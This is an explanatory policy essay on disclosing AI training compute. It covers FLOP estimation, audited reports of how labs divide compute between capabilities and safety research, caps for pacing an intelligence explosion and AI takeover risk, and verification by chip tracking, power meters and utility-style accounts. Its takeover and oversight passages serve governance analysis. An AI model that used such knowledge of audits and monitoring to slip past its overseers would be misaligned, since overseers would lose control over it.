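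As a second example, suppose an outsider estimates one model's training compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with 90 percent bounds a factor of 30 either side. If the error is lognormal, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is ln 30 / 1.645, or about 2.07. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP in American laws is 3.33 times the estimate, and ln 3.33 is about 1.20. The threshold is therefore 0.58 standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance that the model exceeds it is about 28 percent. The chance that the model is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 30 percent. Although the central estimate falls between the two thresholds, the chance that the model's actual compute does too is only 42 percent.

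Suppose a company reports 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the figure is accurate to within 30 percent. The true figure could then be as high as 3.9 × 10^25, which is far below 10^26, so almost the only doubt left is whether the company is telling the truth. If it reported 9 × 10^25 with the same accuracy, there would be about a 25 percent chance that the true figure was above 10^26.

### The objection about false comparisons

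Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's summary, commented that companies count FLOP differently and that a FLOP on an older chip is not worth the same as one on a newer system. Ranking companies by their published totals could therefore be misleading.

This is a real problem, but the present chart already has it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page explains that its figures are not adjusted for arithmetic precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. Differences in counting are also small next to the errors in many outside estimates. For the example model earlier, the narrow and broad rules gave totals less than a factor of two apart. Companies could adopt a common rule, though agreeing on one would take work. Until then, they could state which stages of training each total covers and what number format they used.

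Comparing a company's compute totals with its own earlier totals avoids much of the difficulty of comparing companies. If a developer leaves out 30 percent of its compute every year, its totals are too low but its growth rate is correct. The proposal relies mostly on growth rates, so consistency over time matters more than agreement between companies.

The mix of training stages can change within a company too. A September 2025 analysis, linked from Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Anyone who saw only the two totals might have thought OpenAI was scaling back. Separate figures for pre-training and post-training would have shown the change of approach. They would also help researchers measure the trend in post-training compute, which Ho says there is too little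 public data to do now.

Publishing also puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, because rivals can learn from the figures. McCandlish acknowledged this but thought the issue now mattered more than secrecy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar reason for publishing the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) then released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that labs rarely share such data. Both companies have therefore disclosed something about what their training achieved, but much less about the compute it took.

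### What an exact total would leave open

A perfect FLOP count would not measure how dangerous a model is, nor would it be enough to work out how much of a model's improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could calculate the gain from methods. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. From its scaling curve, which relates compute to performance for a given set of methods, it finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3. Outsiders with only the published totals would have to estimate the 10^26 from test scores. Davidson wants companies to publish the data behind such calculations as well.

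Pretraining loss could supply part of what is missing, but Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Compute and methods are also harder to separate than the Our World in Data article suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some improvements help much more in larger training runs. In its experiments, as Ho recounts them, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Two such improvements, the switch to transformers and a new balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88 percent of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, a shortage of chips would also slow much of the progress that people credit to methods. The evidence is thin, since the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used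 at most about 10^18.

Davidson expects the effect to be small when a company measures its progress every few months, because compute grows little in between. In the invented example, only the company could check the size of the effect, by running its 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain is a factor of 2.5 instead of about 3.

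Better data complicates the split further. Ho suspects that it accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and some of that data comes from other models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained using a larger one, BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A compute total for DistilBERT alone would make this look like a thirtyfold improvement in methods because it would omit the compute used to train BERT.

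Finding better methods takes compute too. Ho cites researchers at leading labs who say that many ideas work in small runs and fail in large ones, so a company has to test them at considerable scale. Two companies could each report 3 × 10^25 FLOP for their newest models even if one had used ten times as much compute as the other on the experiments that led to them.

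## The case for reporting how compute is divided, with audits

A model's training compute total covers only a small part of what its developer does with its chips. A company that runs 100,000 H100s all year has 876 million chip-hours to use. The example run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 17 million of them, or 2 percent. A regulator who knows only that total can't tell whether the company used the other 98 percent to serve customers, run experiments for the next model or do safety research.

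In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. The reports might list AI research, safety research and external inference separately. Lifland would like them to be public but considers only the verified records essential. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) published a detailed version of the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

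### Why the authors link disclosure to slowing AI

The proposal grew out of a campaign to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP reads their letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level appear.

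A government could try to do this by delaying large training runs, and it might need to know only the total compute for each run. Lifland objects that researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, and a government freezes the size of training runs for two years, a run of the same size would then deliver 6.25 times the effective compute. The developer could get that whole gain at once when it next trained a model. Lifland calls this stored-up progress a "software overhang" and adds that China could steal it before anyone used it. To slow improvements in methods as well, a government would have to limit the compute that companies spend on experiments, and it can check such a limit only if it knows how they divide their compute.

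Dean and Larsen therefore pair disclosure with a cap on the share of compute that a company may use for capabilities research. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

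Some people who favour pacing would rather do it another way. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers to stop companies from using their newest models internally. A milder rule is a deployment lag, which lets a developer use a model for AI research only once it is more than a certain number of months old. Lifland and Dean replied to Hubinger on LessWrong. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best if politics allowed. To check a deployment lag, an auditor would need to know which model each internal job ran and be sure of seeing every job. A cap would require much the same records, so this disagreement does little to weaken the case for keeping them.

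Leicht (2026) is more sceptical in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, arguing that nobody has settled what pacing means and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms for it. But Leicht also expects governments to attempt pacing before long, and warns that they will adopt a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### What it offers everyone else

People who don't want to slow AI might still want to know whether companies keep their promises. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team ten months later, and outsiders learned only from a departing leader that the team had at times struggled to get compute. With regular reports on how OpenAI divided its compute, anyone could have checked month by month whether it was keeping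 the promise.

How a lab divides its compute also matters to someone who wants more safety research but no delay in new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute for extra safety work from capabilities research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers only reduces their service. When Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, safety work that uses customers' compute, most heavily at the start, lowers that chance to 51 percent. An assumed 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research.

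These percentages depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured well. The model is more useful for identifying what a regulator would need to see. Extra compute for safety research might come from serving customers or from capabilities research. The effects would differ, but a regulator could not tell which had happened from the total compute used to train a new AI system.

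Officials could also use the figures to interpret reports they already receive. An official who reads in one of California's summaries that the risk from internal use is low would find it useful to know whether internal inference had, for example, tripled since the last summary.

### From the log to the published report

Dean and Larsen's scheme begins with a database in which the company logs all its computing in chip-hours. Each entry belongs to one of four types: research and development, external inference, internal inference, or monitoring, in which one system watches another. The company records who ran the job, when, and on which type of chip. For research jobs, it adds the code and datasets. For inference, it adds the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output is later used in training. It also keeps a transcript of the inference unless it has agreed not to retain the text.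 Dean and Larsen's example entries range from a research job of 96,000 chip-hours to a customer's request that takes less than one.

AI agents complicate the log because they can start jobs themselves. An engineer might ask an agent to improve a training method, and the agent might launch fifty experiments. Under the proposal, the agent's entry would link to the jobs it launched, and each job's entry would link back to the agent, so that an auditor could trace the work to its source.

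The company then converts its chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. Suppose it uses 10 million H100-hours to serve customers and 10 million B200-hours for research. Without conversion, the split appears even. At the useful speeds assumed earlier, a B200 does the work of 2.25 H100s, so research accounts for 22.5 million of 32.5 million H100-equivalent hours, or 69 percent. The company could instead compare the chips by memory speed, which often limits inference. That ratio is about 2.4 and gives research 71 percent. The choice between reasonable ratios makes little difference here, but leaving the chips unconverted would understate research's share by about 20 percentage points.

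Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates its idle compute: spare chips kept ready in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. An auditor needs this estimate to check the log against the number of chips the company has. A company with 500,000 H100s has 168 million chip-hours in a fortnight. If its log covers 150 million and it estimates that 12 million were idle, the auditor will ask about the remaining 6 million.

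Dean and Larsen give an example of the resulting disclosure and a second version showing how it might look after a company had slowed its capabilities research. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any company's records.

| Use of compute | Without pacing (%) | With pacing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Serving customers, with the output later feeding into training | 2 | 1 |
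| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Capabilities research, including training | 64 | 19 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |
| **All compute that advances capabilities** | **66** | **20** |

The bottom row counts output that feeds into training as part of capabilities research, because a company can improve its next model by training on what its present one writes for customers. In the paced version, the share for capabilities work falls by 46 points. Of those, 7 go to misuse classifiers, 7 to other research and 32 to customers, so the company would have much more compute to sell. This may make the plan easier for companies to accept, though it is the reverse of Gan's customer-funded option.

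The share of compute that goes to capabilities work depends on whether idle chips are counted. In the unpaced version, it is 66 percent of all compute but 71 percent of the compute in use. A rule that caps the share would have to specify which measure to use.

Under the proposal, companies would publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with their method, chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, which the company would choose at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If 10 percent of the compute reported as outside capabilities research had actually been used for it, there would be a 96 percent chance that the 30 included at least one misclassified project. If the share were 2 percent, the chance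 would be 45 percent for one report but close to 100 percent over a year of fresh samples. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project from its description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move to financial disclosures or to a regulation with heavier penalties. (Anthropic's prospectus already breaks down its compute spending for investors.) They expect legal liability to make companies check their own figures, since a chief executive who could be punished for a wrong figure will want to be sure of it.

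An independent auditor would then verify the disclosure. The paper describes its basic method as too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to get around it. By the paper's own estimate, stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure, but nobody has yet tried the method on a company with something to hide.

If the error is six percentage points, an audit could easily distinguish the two columns of the table. It would be less useful near the proposed cap, since a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21. It also could not confirm a small increase in safety research, because the error would be larger than the 4 percent that the unpaced company devotes to all research outside capabilities.

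### The line between capabilities and safety research

Much research makes a model both safer and more useful. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces the harm it does by mistake and makes it a better product. A tool that finds the cause of a model's errors might help one team catch deception and another raise test scores.

Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely. They think this matters little as long as a company can't use compute outside this category to greatly advance its models.

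That rule makes sense for enforcing a cap. A company that wants to exempt compute from the cap has to show that the work does little for capabilities, and doubtful cases count against it. The rule works less well as a measure of how much a company cares about safety. Suppose 6 percent of a company's research compute goes to work that helps only safety, 10 percent to work that helps both safety and capabilities, and the rest to capabilities alone. The company could honestly report a safety share of 6 percent or 16 percent, depending on how it counts the mixed work. A company that wants to look responsible will prefer 16 percent, much as utilities have had reasons to prefer some ways of dividing shared costs over others.

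The strict rule might also discourage useful work. If a regulator capped capabilities compute and counted all mixed work under the cap, a lab might drop research that makes its models more reliable before an equally large experiment that makes them more capable. Listing mixed work separately would reduce the problem for public reporting, but a cap would still need a rule for how to treat it. Mixed work is also worth tracking because, in Gan's model, committing compute to safety before anyone knows which techniques will succeed has little downside unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

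### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic has published the most detailed compute allocation figures so far from a leading developer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people and systems oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

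IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that safety research took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Within the part of that research driven by AI, the safety share was about 12 percent.

News outlets interpreted the second figure, 12 percent, differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presents it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work. On IT之家's account, it is the share of AI-driven compute that went to safety research, and Anthropic did not say how much research compute AI-driven work used. Safety research took 6 percent of all research compute, and the safety research within AI-driven work can't exceed that, so AI-driven work took at most about half of the total. Its true share could be 12 percent, as EconoTimes has it, or several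 times that. A required form with fixed definitions would have prevented the confusion.

Anthropic considers its 6 percent figure conservative because it excludes work that advances both safety and capabilities, which Dean and Larsen would also exclude, and a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers. The company also argues, reasonably, that the share understates its effort because safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team of thirty people studying a finished model's internal workings might use less compute in a year than one training run uses in a day.

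Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes customers' use. In Dean and Larsen's unpaced example, research outside capabilities takes 4 percent of all compute. All research together takes 68 percent, so research outside capabilities makes up 5.9 percent of research compute. A reader who compared Anthropic's 6 percent with the example's 4 percent might think Anthropic's share is 50 percent larger, when the two shares are almost the same.

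Outsiders can also learn little about safety's usual share of research compute from a single week. Suppose a lab's research uses 100 units of compute in a week, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and those chips move to serving customers, research uses only 60 units. Safety still uses 6, so its share rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety team has changed nothing.

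Anthropic calculated the figures itself, and outside checks were still only planned. It called the measurements a prototype and acknowledged that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. It also expected its numbers to change if companies agreed to slow down. It planned to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams, so that they could monitor these and other measures. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators have since begun work, and proposes that legislation require them, along with auditing and limits on AI's self-improvement.

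### AI's own part in the research

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at that use. The proposal comes as a task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

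Washington has good reason to want labs to report how they divide their compute. Officials can get some idea of a lab's pace from how many researchers it employs when people do all the research. But once AI agents do much of it, the lab can expand its research by assigning more chips to internal inference, without new hires that outsiders could notice.

Anthropic's September figures are an example of what a company might report. Anthropic graded its research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. To produce the figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542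 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company performed each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the grades.

The method is inventive, but a company's own model did both the investigating and the grading, so an outside check would be valuable. The index is also based on tasks, which vary widely in size. If AI leads a quarter of them, those tasks might use 5 percent of research compute or 50 percent. Dean and Larsen's log could supply the compute figure, because it links agents to the jobs they start, and an auditor could use those links to add up the compute used by AI-directed research. Officials would learn much more from a disclosure rule that required both figures than from one that required only one of them.

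In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They also asked Congress to require independent audits.

### What an outsider can confirm

Anthropic has already given unusual access to METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help explained much of the increase.

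The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact private information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. An auditor of compute allocation could work the same way, but the public would have to trust the auditor, so its independence would matter. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, some of which it uses for its own research and engineering.

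Access to logs would let an auditor check how a company classified its known jobs. Lifland points out that the auditor must also confirm that the company has no computing outside the logs. That requires an inventory of the company's chips from other sources.

Outsiders can already compile part of an inventory of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size would hold 2 percent of the capacity of a developer with 500,000 such chips. New chips are easier to follow, because a handful of firms make the essential parts and one manufacturer, TSMC,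 makes almost all advanced chips. A regulator could require a record of each chip from the factory to the data centre.

Many developers rent their chips rather than own them, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the compute that five leading developers use: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Use can also be hard to define, because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026, and Epoch counts the compute as each company does. This choice could greatly change an allocation report. If the company in Dean and Larsen's unpaced example added 20 units of compute from cloud sales to its 100, the capabilities share would fall from 66 percent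 to 55 without any change in its research.

For rented chips, an auditor can compare the developer's log with the cloud provider's bills. Ansari rates this as possible now, because providers already record the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the power draw for their own business. The comparison is valuable because another company holds these records. For chips that a developer owns and runs itself, the auditor would have to rely on purchase records, inspections and electricity meters.

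Electricity use gives a rough check on whether chips are busy. An H100 and the equipment around it draw about one kilowatt, so a site with 100,000 H100s draws around 100 megawatts at full load. If the operator reports that a third of the chips were idle all month but the meter shows nearly full power for that period, the auditor has reason to ask why. A meter can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

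Software can distinguish some kinds of computing by their patterns of power use, network traffic and memory access. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, though only where the operators cooperated. Such software could help an auditor check the split between training and other computing. It would help much less with the split between capabilities and safety research, since fine-tuning a model to write better code and fine-tuning one to detect misuse can produce similar patterns.

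Chips could eventually keep their own tamper-resistant records. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them suitable mainly for companies that cooperate. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have the feature. That is too late to verify compliance with a cap that began in January 2027.

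Koopmanschap and Barten also list a method for testing what a job did, in which the auditor reruns part of a declared workload and compares the result with the original. A match is strong evidence that the company ran the declared code on the declared data. The auditor would still have to read that code, and probably talk to the people who wrote it, to judge whether the purpose was safety or capabilities.

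## The case for standard cost accounts like those of electric utilities

A compute log records what a company's chips did, but it leaves out salaries, purchased data and the price of the chips. American electric utilities have to report all their costs, and since 1937 they have done so in a format the federal government prescribes. Regulators use the figures to set electricity prices. AI developers could keep similar accounts, though a safety regulator would use them for other purposes.

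### Why regulators standardised the accounts

Standard cost accounts began with railways. American railroads gave favoured customers secret discounts, and regulators could hardly judge whether a price was fair without knowing what the service cost. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* credits standard accounting and open price schedules with ending the secret deals.

By the 1920s, a few holding companies controlled much of the electricity industry through layers of subsidiaries. A local utility often bought equipment and management from a sister company at a price the group chose, so a state regulator who saw only the local books could not tell what the service cost. The biggest holding companies went bankrupt in the Great Depression. In 1935, Congress broke up the holding companies and brought the industry under federal regulation (Phenomenal World, 2026).

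From 1922, the Federal Power Commission had a set of accounts for companies that held federal water-power licences. On 1 January 1937 it replaced them with a uniform system of accounts for every electric utility under its authority. Its successor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), still runs the system, and most states require the same accounts or similar ones.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform System of Accounts Prescribed for Public Utilities and Licensees* (2020) gives each type of cost a three-digit number. Numbers in the 300s are for plant, those in the 500s for producing and delivering power, and those in the 900s mostly for customer service and administration. A utility may use its own numbers internally if it keeps a key that matches them to the official ones. It must keep its books monthly and normally close them at the end of each calendar year. A large utility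 must also keep separate cost records for each power station. Utilities divide employees' pay among accounts according to the time spent on each kind of work. When a utility doesn't know where a cost belongs, it must ask the commission.

Electric utilities record plant at its "original cost", meaning what it cost the first owner that used it for public service. If one company builds a power station for $10 million and sells it to a sister company for $15 million, the station's original cost is still $10 million, so the two companies cannot raise electricity prices by selling plant to each other.

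### How a rate case works

In a rate case, a regulator examines a utility's costs and sets the prices it may charge. State commissions handle most cases about the prices households and businesses pay, while FERC handles wholesale power and long-distance transmission.

Every large utility files a public annual report called FERC Form 1, so the regulator starts with years of figures. The form includes the usual financial statements and lists what each sizeable power station cost, how much fuel it burned and how much electricity it produced. FERC's *Uniform System of Accounts* supplies the definitions behind the form, so an outsider can compare two companies' coal plants and ask why one spends 6 cents to produce a kilowatt-hour and the other 4.

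To change its prices, a utility files a request based on a test year, a 12-month period whose costs represent those of the years ahead. *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026), a briefing for Montana legislators, describes two versions. A historic test year uses recent results, adjusted for changes the utility can already measure, and a future test year uses forecasts.

The utility also calculates its rate base, which is roughly the money investors still have tied up in plant that serves customers. If it spent $1.5 billion on plant and has since recovered $500 million through depreciation, its rate base is $1 billion. The commission decides what return investors may earn on that amount. The total the utility may collect in a year, its revenue requirement, is then:

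revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × rate base

Suppose the utility has operating costs of $340 million, depreciation of $50 million and taxes of $30 million, and the commission allows a return of 8 percent. The return comes to $80 million and the revenue requirement to $500 million. If the utility sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, its average price is 10 cents.

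A utility's customers repay its operating costs dollar for dollar but pay a return only on its rate base, so the account a cost goes into affects the utility's profit. *The Power of Accounting* (2024) found that utilities increased their investment in cloud computing after state commissions let them add its cost to the rate base.

Next, the commission divides the $500 million among classes of customer, such as households and data centres. Cappers describes the method, called cost allocation. The utility works out what function each cost serves, then what drives that cost, then how much each class contributes to the driver. People can reasonably disagree about the driver. Suppose transmission lines account for $60 million of the $500 million. The commission could split that amount according to how much energy each class uses, because the lines carry power all year, or according to each class's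 demand in the busiest hour, because engineers size the lines for that hour.

In this example, 200,000 households use 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year and data centres use 3 billion. In the busiest hour, on a summer evening, households draw 600 megawatts and data centres 400.

| Rule for dividing the $60 million | Households' share | Data centres pay | Households pay | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
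| Energy used over the year | 40% | $36 million | $24 million | $120 |
| Demand in the busiest hour | 60% | $24 million | $36 million | $180 |

Each household pays $60 a year more under the second rule, although the lines cost the same and nobody has made a mistake. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) argues that utilities can use such choices to give large technology companies discounts at the public's expense. Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) points out that making data centres cover the costs they cause is harder than it sounds. Idaho now requires any new customer above 50 megawatts to pay for all the equipment the utility would not have needed "but for the new large load". Glosser's *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (2026) notes that disputes can still arise over who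 should pay for spare capacity.

The utility's executives and experts defend all these figures in written testimony under oath. Other parties, typically a state consumer advocate and large industrial customers, can join the case. They send the utility written questions, which it must answer, and file testimony of their own. If the utility claims $30 million for repairs, a factory owners' group can demand the contracts and hire an engineer to argue that $20 million would have been enough. Lawyers cross-examine the witnesses at a hearing. Most of the record is public, and parties usually sign confidentiality agreements to see the rest.

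The commission also reviews whether the utility spent prudently. Glosser describes the test as whether an investment was reasonable given what the utility knew at the time. A separate test is whether the plant is "used and useful" to customers. Suppose the utility built a $100 million substation for a data centre whose owner later cancelled the project. The decision may have been prudent if the owner had signed a contract, but the substation serves nobody. If the commission leaves it out of the rate base, the allowed return falls by $8 million a year. With a 25-year life, depreciation falls by another $4 million. Customers then pay $488 million instead of $500 million, before any change in tax, and the utility's shareholders bear the loss.

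Finally, the commission issues a written decision, which the parties can challenge in court. A utility that can't document a cost may never recover it, so it has good reason to keep thorough records.

### Proposals to regulate AI as a utility

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, explains that American utility law has also covered railways, banks and blacksmiths. There is no fixed test for which businesses qualify, but they tend to provide services that many other activities depend on, in markets where competition works poorly.

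The fullest legal argument comes from Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate the first two, and the article argues that the high cost of developing models also favours large companies. It would apply several tools of utility law:

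- Structural separation would stop a cloud company from also owning businesses that compete with its customers.
- Equal-access rules would make companies serve similar customers on similar terms.
- Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch suppliers.

Under older equal-access rules, companies had to file their prices publicly, and regulators sometimes set the prices themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that cloud providers offer uniform, public prices. A company could publish these prices without revealing the cost of its service or how it divides its computing. Their article also favours structural separation, partly because it is easy to enforce. A regulator can easily find out whether a cloud company owns an AI developer. Checking whether the company treats that developer's rivals fairly requires close monitoring, as standard cost accounts would.

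Later proposals also concentrate on competition. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) objects to private discounts much like those the railroads gave and recommends six reforms, including structural separation and identity checks on customers, but not standard cost accounts. A 2026 proposal by Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan would forbid AI companies from discriminating unreasonably among the businesses that build on their models. Its main example, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, is Windsurf, a coding company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

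Casper and colleagues come closest to proposing standard accounts, since they want itemised reports of both compute and cost. But their rules cover the development of one model at a time, whereas a utility's accounts cover the whole company. Ordinary accounting rules do not fill the gap either. American standards have no rule written specifically for AI, according to *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), by the accounting firm Crowe.

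Nobody appears to have published a uniform system of accounts for AI developers. The one below adapts utility practice, and no organisation has endorsed it.

### A chart of accounts for an AI developer

Suppose a developer has about 114,000 H100s, which provide about 1 billion chip-hours a year. Each chip-hour costs $2, including electricity and buildings, and the developer spends another $1 billion on staff and data. The table shows what its annual filing might contain, using invented amounts. The account numbers leave gaps for later additions, as FERC's do.

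| Account | Chip-hours (millions) | Compute ($ millions) | Staff and data ($ millions) | Total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 Main training runs | 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 520 Experiments | 250 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| 530 Post-training | 150 | 300 | 250 | 550 |
| 540 Internal inference | 100 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| 550 Customer service | 300 | 600 | 130 | 730 |
| 560 Safety work | 30 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
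| 570 Idle capacity | 70 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **2,000** | **1,000** | **3,000** |

**Main training runs.** The developer would keep a separate record for each run, including abandoned runs, just as a utility keeps one for each power station. A regulator could use this line to check claims about compute thresholds. At the useful speed assumed in earlier examples, 100 million H100-hours yield about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer said it had no model above 10^26 FLOP, the regulator could check the individual records to see whether several smaller runs explained the total.

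**Experiments.** This developer uses two and a half times as many chip-hours for experiments as for its main runs. A regulator could take a sharp rise in experimental chip-hours as a sign that better methods were on the way, months before the company used them in a large run.

A regulator could use the post-training account to tell whether a company was making its models more capable through reinforcement learning while its main training runs stayed the same size. The account would include the attempts a model generates during training, even though generating them is technically inference.

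The hours spent on internal inference show how much the company relies on its own AI for research, which its payroll would not show. The account needs a rule to prevent double counting. When an AI agent launches an experiment, the agent's own computing could go in account 540 and the experiment's in account 520.

**Customer service.** A regulator could compare this cost with sales to see whether the company charges customers less than it costs to serve them. The line also shows how much computing the company could move into research at short notice. Accounts 510 to 540 total 600 million chip-hours, and the company could increase that total by 25 percent by taking half the chips that serve customers.

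Safety work accounts for 3 percent of chip-hours but 5 percent of all spending and 10 percent of spending on staff and data. A regulator who saw only chip-hours would underestimate safety work that relies mainly on people, as Anthropic says its own safety research does.

The idle capacity line would help an auditor match the filing to the company's chips, and it could also reveal spare capacity for a large run. The 70 million idle hours would be enough for about 10^26 FLOP if the company could use them together. But many of those hours would come from short gaps and broken machines, so the regulator would need to know how many chips were idle at once and for how long.

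The main advantage of standard cost accounts over a stand-alone compute report is that their totals have to agree with records kept for other reasons. The company must account to its lenders and the tax authorities for what it spends on wages, cloud services and suppliers. If it reclassifies $100 million of experiments as safety work, its reported spending on experiments must fall by the same amount. With fixed definitions, a regulator could notice the shift from one year to the next and ask for the records behind it, though the accounts alone would not show whether the new label was right.

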